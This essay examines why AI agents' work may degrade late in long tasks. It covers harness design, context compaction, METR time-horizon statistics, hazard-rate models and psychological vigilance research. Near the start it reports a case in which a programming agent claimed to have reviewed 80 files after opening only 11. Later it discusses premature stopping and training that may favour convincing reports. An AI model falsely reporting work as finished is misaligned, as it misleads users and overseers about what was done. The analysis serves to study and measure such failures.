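# Why AI Agents' Work Gets Worse Late in Long Tasks, and How to Measure It

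## Long agentic tasks and three meanings of "getting worse"

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool and reads the result. Companies now let agents work unattended for hours to write code or clear a backlog of documents. Users complain that the last part of the work is often careless or missing, and that the agent sometimes reports it as finished anyway. Because these complaints mix several different failures, it is hard to tell whether the quality of an agent's work really falls during a task, and why it might.

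*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) recounts a case that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described to the magazine Fortune. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent said it had done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. This is a second-hand account of one user's experience, so it cannot show how common such failures are. It also omits most of the details needed to diagnose the failure, such as which 11 files the agent opened and how large they were. Still, "getting worse" describes the case poorly, because nothing in the account suggests that the agent checked the eleventh file less well than the first.

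### How an agent works through a task

A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final answer, and a trajectory is the full record of a run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a run of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the software executes the command, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A long task can take hundreds of these cycles. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, and control returns to the user.

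Unless a developer has added a check, nothing in that cycle tests whether the work is complete. A message that all 80 files are done ends the run even if the agent has finished only 11.

Developers call the surrounding software the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the loop, tools, context management and guardrails among the harness's parts. The context is the text the model reads before producing its next output. According to Anthropic's documentation, the context in Claude Code contains the conversation so far, file contents, command output, system instructions and any saved notes. Its maximum size, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text.

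Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an interactive simulation of a Claude Code session with a 200,000-token window, gives illustrative sizes. Nearly 8,000 tokens of standing material load before the user types anything, and the request adds 45. Four source files take between 1,100 and 2,400 tokens each, and an edit takes about 500. At those sizes, reading and editing 80 files would bring the context to roughly 186,000 tokens, close to the limit before the agent had run any tests. Eleven files would bring it to about 32,000. So if the files in Russell's case were of ordinary length, the window was still more than four fifths empty when the agent opened its last one, and lack of room does not explain why it stopped there.

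When the context approaches the limit, the harness has to remove something. The usual method is compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary so that the same run can continue. In the simulation, the summary takes up 12 percent as much space as the conversation it replaces. It keeps the user's requests, important code snippets, errors and their fixes, and pending tasks, but drops the full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. Anthropic's documentation warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may also be lost. Compaction is difficult because, as Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains, it sometimes becomes clear that a detail is important only after the summary has dropped it.

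A context reset is more drastic. The harness clears the context and starts a fresh one with only a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. According to Anthropic's post on harness design, compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean slate. A reset does, but it relies on the handoff containing enough for the agent to continue the work.

Training also shapes what the model does at each turn of the loop. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each finished run a reward, and training makes the kinds of output that earned high rewards more likely. Because the reward covers the whole run, one failed tool call among hundreds has minimal effect on it, according to Cursor, the maker of another programming agent. If the scoring procedure overlooks a skipped file, the reward does not change.

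### Three claims about decline

The claim that longer tasks fail more often is based on comparing the success rates of whole tasks of different lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third when the context was left to grow naturally. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, also concluded that failure increases with task length, though not in proportion to it. Neither result shows whether an agent performs worse at the thirtieth step than at the third step of the same task.

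A separate claim is that agents do later steps worse than equally hard earlier ones. Testing it requires comparing steps within a run, and the difficult part is finding steps that are equally hard. In a software project, for example, the last steps often combine everything built before, which would be harder for anyone. The position effect is the difference in quality between early and late work of the same difficulty. It need not be negative. In Anthropic's harness experiments, web designs generally scored higher over successive rounds before levelling off. However, the agent was revising a single product with a critic's comments, which is easier than handling new material late in a run.

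"Getting worse" can also mean that agents do less work, either by stopping or by skipping steps near the end of a task. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data analyses, found that the average number of steps per user request fell by 4.3 between the early and late stages of a task. The paper suggests that agents set up their code and data early, then rely on what they have built, so they explore and check less. Some of the drop is reasonable, since agents don't need to load the same data twice. But some of it comes from skipped checks, which can let an early error survive, and the step count doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each.

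Suppose an agent must compare 100 invoices with their purchase orders and mark each one as matching or not. The invoices are equally hard and in random order. The table shows three such agents. The steady agent judges every invoice with 99 percent accuracy. The declining agent opens every invoice but judges the last 20 carelessly. The skipping agent checks the first 80 well, then marks the other 20 as matching without opening them. Six of those 20 do not match, so it gets 14 right by luck.

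| Imaginary agent | Invoices opened | Accuracy on 1–80 | Accuracy on 81–100 | Chance that all 100 verdicts are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | 99% | 99% | 37% |
| Declining | 100 | 99% | 70% | below 0.1% |
| Skipping | 80 | 99% | 70% | 0 |

The steady agent would get every invoice right in about 90 percent of 10-invoice jobs, but in only 37 percent of 100-invoice jobs. Longer jobs fail more often even though the agent checks the hundredth invoice as well as the first. A manager who looked only at the failed jobs might wrongly conclude that the agent's work gets worse towards the end.

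The declining and skipping agents have the same scores in both parts of the job. Anyone who graded only the verdicts would see the same decline in both and might call it a loss of care. The trajectory shows the difference, because it records which invoices each agent opened. Better judgement on late items would help the declining agent but not the skipping agent, which never applied its judgement to the last 20.

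Two measures help distinguish these matters. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies how long a language model can keep carrying out a simple plan it has been given. It defines step accuracy as the share of cases in which the model moves correctly from one state to the next, whether or not the earlier state was right. Task accuracy is the share of runs in which the model completes the whole task without a mistake. For the steady agent, step accuracy is 99 percent at every invoice, and task accuracy is 37 percent over 100 invoices. This definition of task accuracy is strict, because a run counts as a failure even if the model later repairs its mistake. For most practical purposes, a repaired mistake does no harm if the whole task ends up correct.

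The proviso about the earlier state matters because one error can make every later result wrong. Suppose the agent also keeps a running total of the money owed, and at invoice 40 it adds 910 dollars instead of 190. Every total from there on is 720 dollars too high, even if the agent adds the remaining 60 amounts correctly. A grader who compared each total with the true one would find them all correct through invoice 39 and all wrong from invoice 40 on, which looks like a collapse. Step accuracy counts one error, at invoice 40, and 60 correct additions after it.

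Skipped work complicates measurement because the grader has to decide which items to count. If the grader counts only the invoices that the skipping agent opened, its step accuracy stays at 99 percent and the omission doesn't show. Counting all the invoices it was supposed to open makes the omission appear as a late decline. A sound report gives coverage (the share of assigned items that the agent worked on) separately from accuracy on those items. In Russell's case, coverage was 11 out of 80, or about 14 percent, and accuracy on the 11 is unknown. The false report is a separate failure, since if the agent had stopped at the same point and admitted it, the user would have known the work was unfinished.

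### Why an agent does not tire

A person who spends an afternoon checking files may get better with practice or worse with tiredness. Psychologists have also found that people become worse at detecting rare signals as a monitoring task goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. An agent's late mistakes can look similar but may have different causes.

The model, however, has no part that could tire. Its output for a given context depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and in ordinary use these stay fixed during a run. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic on complaints that an earlier Claude model had declined since its launch: "The model file never changes and is immutable once loaded." Because its weights are fixed, the model neither tires nor improves with practice. As *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out, an agent that resolves a difficult request today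 starts from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow, unless something outside the model has stored the lesson. Within a run, whatever the agent seems to have learned is text in its context.

Suppose a harness pauses a run after six hours and, the next morning, sends the model exactly the context it would have sent the evening before. The same weights process the same text, so the probabilities of each possible next action are the same as they would have been without the pause. The six hours of work affect the model only through the text they added to the context. Codex illustrates this because, according to Bolin, it sends the full history with every request and does not rely on the server to store the previous one. The "attention budget" that Anthropic's engineers describe is likewise used up by tokens rather than elapsed time.

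There are exceptions to the fixed weights in both research and commercial practice. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes experiments in which a model does this. Cursor retrains its model on users' interactions and can release a new version about every five hours, so a very long job could in principle finish on different weights than it started with. But that change would come from Cursor's retraining, not from the length of the job.

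Clock time can also affect an agent's work through the harness. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that, when a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness would clear the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming faster. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn of the session. The agent continued with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. These symptoms looked like fatigue that a break had not relieved, but the model's weights had not changed.

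The same update covers two changes that made the agent worse from the first step of a session. One lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons, and the other instructed it to keep its text short. Users who say that an agent "has got worse" may therefore be comparing this month with last month, rather than early work with late work in one run. Providers also don't necessarily weaken a model at busy times. Willison (2025) quotes an Anthropic post that blamed an earlier spell of poor responses on infrastructure bugs and said the company never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

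Any difference late in a run must therefore come from the context, the state of the work or the harness. The state of the work means the files, databases and half-built programs that the agent has changed so far. The model sees them only through its context, but they are a separate source because clearing the context does not repair a broken file.

An agent's work may get worse late in a long task for several reasons. A longer context may make it harder for the model to find and use the relevant passage. The model's own earlier errors in that context may make further errors more likely, which is called self-conditioning. Compaction may drop an instruction that a later step needs. Faults the agent left in the files early on may make later work harder, whoever does it. Training may have favoured short runs or convincing reports, and so encouraged premature stopping, in which the agent ends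 a run or declares it finished while required work remains. Some models may hurry to finish when there are signs that the context window is nearly full, which developers call context anxiety. Finally, even if the agent does not change during the run, a small, constant chance of error at each step may add up.

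## How small error rates add up over a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one error makes the final result wrong. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting all n steps right is p^n. For the steady agent with its 100 invoices, that is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

Solving p^n = s for n gives n = ln(s)/ln(p), the longest task the agent completes at a chosen success rate s. The table applies both formulas to two agents whose step accuracy differs by less than one percentage point.

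| Step accuracy | Steps at 99% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 22 | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 223 | 693 | 90% | 37% |

When errors are rare, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can manage tasks ten times as long. A short test of single steps would barely distinguish an agent with a 1 percent error rate from one with a 0.1 percent rate. On a 1,000-step task, the first would almost never succeed, while the second would succeed more than a third of the time.

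The formula assumes that the agent never repairs an error. If an agent makes an error at 1 percent of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten, its effective error rate is 0.1 percent, and the second row of the table applies (ignoring the extra steps that repairs take). The formula also assumes that every run has the same error rate. If half the runs have no errors and the other half have an error rate of 2 percent, the average is still 1 percent, but 57 percent of 100-step runs succeed instead of 37 percent, because the errors are concentrated in runs that would have failed anyway.

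### METR's time horizon

Most real tasks do not divide into equal steps, so researchers need another measure of length. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a human expert needs for the task. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time human experts need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

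To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt pass or fail. METR fits a curve of success rate against human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid human time for 29 percent of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

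A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task and does not directly measure how long an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Human minutes therefore do not convert into agent steps at a fixed rate.

The 50 percent horizon has risen quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. A handful of tasks could also change the estimate substantially. When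 METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7.

By the middle of 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to show the limits of the best models. METR warned on its page that values above 16 hours were unreliable, and in June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's newest results, from November 2026, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the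 length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

METR's time horizon trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

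### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explained why an agent's horizon limits it even when a two-day task can be split into two one-day tasks. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work and a 50 percent chance of completing Tuesday's has only a 25 percent chance of completing both.

Ord's model uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. He proposed that an agent's hazard rate stays constant over a task when the task's length is measured in the minutes it would take a human. The chance of success on a task that would take a human t minutes is then exp(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate. This has the same form as p^n, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so the 50 percent horizon is the agent's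 half-life.

On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its 59-minute half-life, the 80 percent horizon should be 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, a difference Ord judged to be within the noise. Across models, his curve fitted roughly as well as METR's with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

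The human success rates in METR's data did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded on about half of tasks 1.5 hours long and still succeeded on more than 20 percent of tasks 12 hours long. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of 0.4 percent. Ord's essay gives 6.25 percent because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, but under a constant hazard the rate should be squared. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the curve might combine people of different ability.

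### A hazard rate that falls with task length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which success on a task of length t is S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k). The added parameter k determines how the hazard changes with task length. When k = 1, the curve is Ord's half-life model. The hazard rises with length when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1.

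Hamilton's estimates of k were mostly around 0.6 for models and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because k was statistically significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an additional adjustable number always fits at least as well.

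For a task m times as long as the 50 percent horizon, the Weibull formula gives a success rate of 0.5^(m^k). If the task is twice as long as the horizon and k = 1, the success rate is 0.5^2, or 25 percent. With k = 0.6, the exponent is 2^0.6, or about 1.52, so the success rate is about 35 percent. The last column of the table shows what each value of k would mean for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one 40-hour working week.

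| k | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | At twice the horizon | At ten times the horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 25% | 0.1% | 35 minutes |
| 0.6 (typical model) | 84% | 35% | 6% | 2 minutes |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 41% | 20% | under 2 seconds |

A lower k therefore helps on very long tasks but hurts on short ones that have to be right. The value of k for people also accounts for the result that the half-life model missed, since it gives a 22 percent success rate at eight times the 50 percent length.

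As models improved, λ shrank while k changed little, so newer models fail less at every task length, but their success falls off with length in much the same way. METR's own note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) supports this. METR compared curves by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and the best one used the same steepness for every model.

METR's standard curve is the log-logistic, in which the probability of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is task length, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets the steepness. The odds of success fall by the same factor each time the length doubles. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply that the odds fall by about a third with each doubling of human time, which happens to match what *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found per doubling of steps. At that steepness, METR's curve, like Hamilton's, has a hazard that falls with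 length instead of staying constant.

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Ord reports that the log-logistic fits slightly better than the Weibull, and in METR's comparison the two predicted about equally well. Yet the 99 percent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time, is 20 times shorter under the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls horizons at 99 percent reliability "deeply uncertain", so neither curve can be relied on to give a safe task length at that level.

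More data of the same kind would improve the estimate only slowly. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 runs in a row, and one with a true rate of 97 percent has a 5 percent chance. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Failures on easy tasks distort the fitted curve. The log-logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fit shallower at every task length. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the only change was to turn failures into successes. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

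### What a falling hazard says about a single run

METR's data cannot show that an agent six hours into a job is less likely to make a fatal error than one that has just begun. Ord's title seems to suggest this, and so to contradict the users' complaint, because it describes hazard rates that decline "as a task goes on". But each run is recorded only as a pass or a fail, so a failed eight-hour task counts the same whether the agent made the fatal error in the first minute or the last. The curve compares six-hour tasks with seven-hour tasks, rather than following an agent's work from the sixth hour into the seventh.

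The curve's shape also depends on how well human time approximates difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating the two and found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. The more likely explanation is that METR's half-hour tasks are not much harder for a model than its two-minute ones. Reading the curve as a hazard would instead imply that agents almost stop failing at minute 2 and start again at minute 30.

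Errors in the human times also lower the fitted k. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Some tasks are therefore listed as longer or shorter than they really are, which makes the measured success rate fall more gradually with length than the true one. METR tried to correct for this by adding noise to the data, measuring how the horizons moved and extrapolating back to no noise. For Opus 4.6 on the Weibull curve, the corrected horizons imply a k of about 0.66, up from about 0.5. METR stresses how uncertain this correction is, and it still leaves k below 1, but it suggests that part of the apparent fall in hazard comes from mislabelled tasks.

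Another part probably comes from mixing runs that have different error rates. Imagine that half of all runs fail at 1 percent per step and half at 10 percent, and that neither rate changes. At the first step, the pooled hazard is the average, 5.5 percent. After 20 steps, 82 percent of the reliable runs are still going, but only 12 percent of the unreliable ones are. The survivors are now mostly reliable runs, so the pooled hazard has fallen to about 2.2 percent even though no agent has improved.

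METR's results show this kind of mixture. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on each of those tasks, six runs of the same task would all have ended the same way on only about 3 percent of them. So tasks of similar length carry very different risks for the same agent. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, noting that every task could have a constant hazard even if the combined results did not show one.

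Mixing can even hide worsening performance. Suppose both groups in the example above get steadily worse, and by the twenty-first step their error rates have risen by half, to 1.5 and 15 percent. The pooled hazard still falls, from 5.5 percent to about 2.6 percent. So k can be below 1 whether agents improve, stay the same or get worse during a run.

The same caution applies to the difference in k between models (0.6) and people (0.37). METR has separate results for each model, but its human curve pools many people. Differences in skill among those people would lower the human k even if none of them recovered from mistakes better than an agent.

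### Long tasks as a different kind of work

The p^n formula suits work like processing invoices, where a longer job repeats the same step more times. METR deliberately leaves such jobs out of its task suite. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or many copies of a model could split them up. Its typical multi-hour task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Agents may therefore fail more often on the suite's long tasks because the work is of a different kind.

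One hypothesis in *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay that draws on its author's experience at METR, is that long tasks need more judgement. A one-minute programming task may be a single ten-line function with an obvious test of success, while an eight-hour task involves design choices that are hard to score, and a month's work may involve finding out what a client wants. Long tasks may also need specialised know-how that is hard to look up. Many of METR's long tasks are cryptography or machine learning problems, but according to the essay, this probably doesn't explain METR's results, since models know those fields well.

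Another hypothesis is that agents do worse on long tasks because they manage time and resources poorly. Writing a short function takes little planning, but getting the best score from a machine-learning experiment in eight hours requires deciding how to divide up the time and computing power. According to the essay, models are bad at judging how long their own work takes and often persist with an approach that is failing.

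All of these difficulties can be present from the first step. An agent might have an error rate of 0.5 percent throughout a simple 10-step task and 2 percent throughout a subtle 100-step one. It would complete 95 percent of the short tasks and 13 percent of the long ones without getting worse during either.

METR's evaluation of Mythos 5 offers some support for the hypothesis about judgement. The model sometimes misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. Such a mistake at the start can make a run fail, however carefully the agent carries out the remaining steps. METR did not report how many of these failures occurred, so it is unclear what share of all failures they account for.

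The essay calls the accumulation of random errors "definitely part of the explanation", with two reservations. The time a task takes a human is not necessarily proportional to the number of steps an agent takes, and a simple version of the idea cannot explain why the same model has different horizons in different fields. The remaining hypothesis is the only one of the five in which length itself makes an agent worse. Models have mostly been trained on short tasks, so a run of tens of millions of tokens may put them in situations unlike those in training, and self-conditioning may add to their errors.

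Hamilton's finding that k is below 1 limits how much these other hypotheses can explain. If long tasks were much harder per minute of human time, or if agents deteriorated badly during them, success should fall faster than a constant hazard implies, and k should be above 1. An agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks completes about 35 percent of eight-hour ones, whereas a constant hazard would give 25 percent. Greater difficulty or late deterioration may still play a part if mixing, mislabelled lengths or successful repairs more than cancel their effect. But neither is needed to explain why agents fail more often at longer tasks, because small errors at a constant rate would produce an even steeper drop.

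That fact doesn't count against a late decline either. Suppose an agent's error rate on the same 100 invoices rises evenly from 0.5 percent on the first to 1.5 percent on the last. It would get every invoice right in 37 percent of jobs, the same as the steady agent, and so would an agent that improved from 1.5 percent to 0.5 percent. We could distinguish the three by also testing them on 50-invoice jobs, where the agent that gets worse would succeed 69 percent of the time, the steady one 61 percent and the one that improves 53 percent. This comparison works only because all the invoices are equally hard. When tasks vary as much as METR's, someone has to grade the steps within each run.

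## How psychologists measure attention over time on a task

Psychologists have compared early and late performance within a single task since the Second World War. British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more of them as each watch went on, even though they were extensively trained and had an obvious motive to try hard. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem. The psychologist Norman Mackworth carried it out, and his experiments became the model for later research on this decline, called the vigilance decrement.

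### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white dial in equal jumps, one per second. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to report this double jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, reports 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than one jump in a hundred was a double jump.

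In Mackworth's 1948 paper, observers who watched for two hours without a break detected about 84 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74 percent in the second, 73 percent in the third and 72 percent in the fourth. Later experiments also found that most of the decline comes early. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Mackworth's observers therefore probably got worse within the first half-hour, but his half-hour blocks were too long to show it.

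Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Some observers had to wait for a telephone message while they watched the clock. Waiting made them worse overall, but when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder, detection rose sharply. So people could still see the double jumps late in a watch. Mackworth told other observers in advance to be on high alert, and to expect more signals, when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this had no effect. A half-hour rest restored detection fully.

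### How a vigilance experiment works

A vigilance experiment keeps the task equally hard from start to finish, so harder material cannot explain a late decline in performance. The experimenter decides in advance when each signal will appear, so they know about every miss. The analyst divides the session into equal blocks and compares performance across them.

The rate of ordinary events also has to stay constant. People detect fewer signals when the display changes more often, even if signals make up the same share of the changes.

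People need to practise before the session, because those still learning the task during the first block may improve enough to hide a decline. The practice should have the same signal rate as the real session. If signals are more frequent in practice, people start the session expecting too many and report even doubtful ones. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer, and detection falls for a reason unrelated to tiredness.

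Because signals are rare, each observer supplies little data. With 12 signals in a block, a single miss lowers the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, so researchers average over many people. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, warn that the resulting smooth curve rarely fits any individual. If each observer's performance dropped suddenly, but at a different time, the average would still decline gradually.

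### Sensitivity and criterion

The detection rate doesn't count false alarms, in which an observer reports a signal that isn't there. As *Beyond detection rate* argues, relying on it alone hides changes in people's willingness to report a signal. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates that willingness from the ability to tell signals from other events.

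Signal detection theory uses counts of hits (reports of real signals) and false alarms (reports when there was no signal). It assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence for a signal. The strength of this evidence follows one bell curve for ordinary events and another, shifted towards stronger evidence, for signals. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff.

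Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cutoff above the midpoint between them, so a higher c means a more reluctant observer. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28. If the two curves have the same width, z(hits) = d′/2 − c and z(false alarms) = −d′/2 − c. Solving these equations gives:

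d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The table applies the formulas to an imaginary observer early in a session and to three ways the same observer might have changed by the end.

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Late, more reluctant | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Late, less sensitive | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
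| Late, inattentive a fifth of the time | 72% | 8% | 1.99 | 0.41 |

The reluctant observer and the less sensitive one both detect 80 percent of signals. The reluctant observer makes half as many false alarms as at the start, and d′ has barely changed. This observer can still distinguish signals from ordinary events almost as well as before, but has become less willing to report them. The less sensitive observer makes twice as many false alarms as at the start, because signals and ordinary events have become harder to tell apart.

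When signals are rare, growing reluctance to report them can raise an observer's overall accuracy. Suppose that 10 events in 1,000 are signals. Early in the session, the observer catches 9 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so 90 percent of all judgements are correct. Later, the more reluctant observer catches 8 and raises about 50 false alarms, so nearly 95 percent are correct. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the observer had improved, although missed signals had doubled from 1 to 2.

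Lapses of attention can distort both measures. The inattentive observer reports nothing for a fifth of the time, perhaps because of daydreaming, and otherwise performs exactly as before. Hits and false alarms both fall by a fifth, so the formulas give lower sensitivity and greater reluctance to report, even though neither has changed while the person is paying attention. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, point out that such lapses are hard to distinguish from a combination of real changes in sensitivity and reluctance.

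### What gets worse during a watch

Early applications of the theory gave conflicting results. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time on task to a stricter criterion. The same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell as people watched a clock whose hand moved steadily but occasionally paused.

Raja Parasuraman proposed in the late 1970s that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. In one of his experiments, some people listened for a tone hidden in bursts of noise, while others listened for a slightly louder tone in a series of tones. Only the second group had to remember a standard. Hits and false alarms declined in both tasks, whether the sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, but d′ fell only for people comparing loudness at the faster rate.

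A 1995 analysis by Judi See and colleagues then suggested that losses of sensitivity were much more common. Measured sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the 138 experimental conditions it covered, which came from 42 studies.

Some of those falls may be artefacts, because many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms. For example, an observer's true d′ might stay at 3.5 while c rises from 0.75 to 1.25. Hits would drop from 84 to 69 percent, and the true false-alarm rate would drop from 0.6 to 0.1 percent. With 100 ordinary events in each block, the most likely number of false alarms is zero in both. Because z(0) is infinite, analysts have to replace the zero with a small number. If they count it as half a false alarm, measured d′ falls from 3.6 to 3.1, although the observer has only become more reluctant to report a signal.

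David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek tested this criticism in 2016. People watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For another, some named animals without four legs, and these lures were as frequent as the targets. People responded to the lures often enough for the researchers to measure false alarms. When the researchers grouped all the non-target words together, sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups. When they compared targets only with lures, sensitivity no longer fell, but people still became more reluctant to respond. However, Klein and Feltmate warn against concluding that sensitivity never falls, because they think the criticism applies mainly to short, easy tasks and leaves out much of the earlier research.

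A newer method identifies lapses by varying the strength of the signal. Someone who has become reluctant to report signals misses weak ones but still reports obvious ones, whereas someone who isn't paying attention misses both. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this method and found lower sensitivity, greater reluctance and more lapses late in a task. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021) replicated the study online, comparing the first and last four minutes. It found decisive evidence for more lapses and strong evidence for greater reluctance, but only weak evidence for lower sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2022) reanalysed results from 553 people on a different task and also attributed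 the decline to reluctance and lapses.

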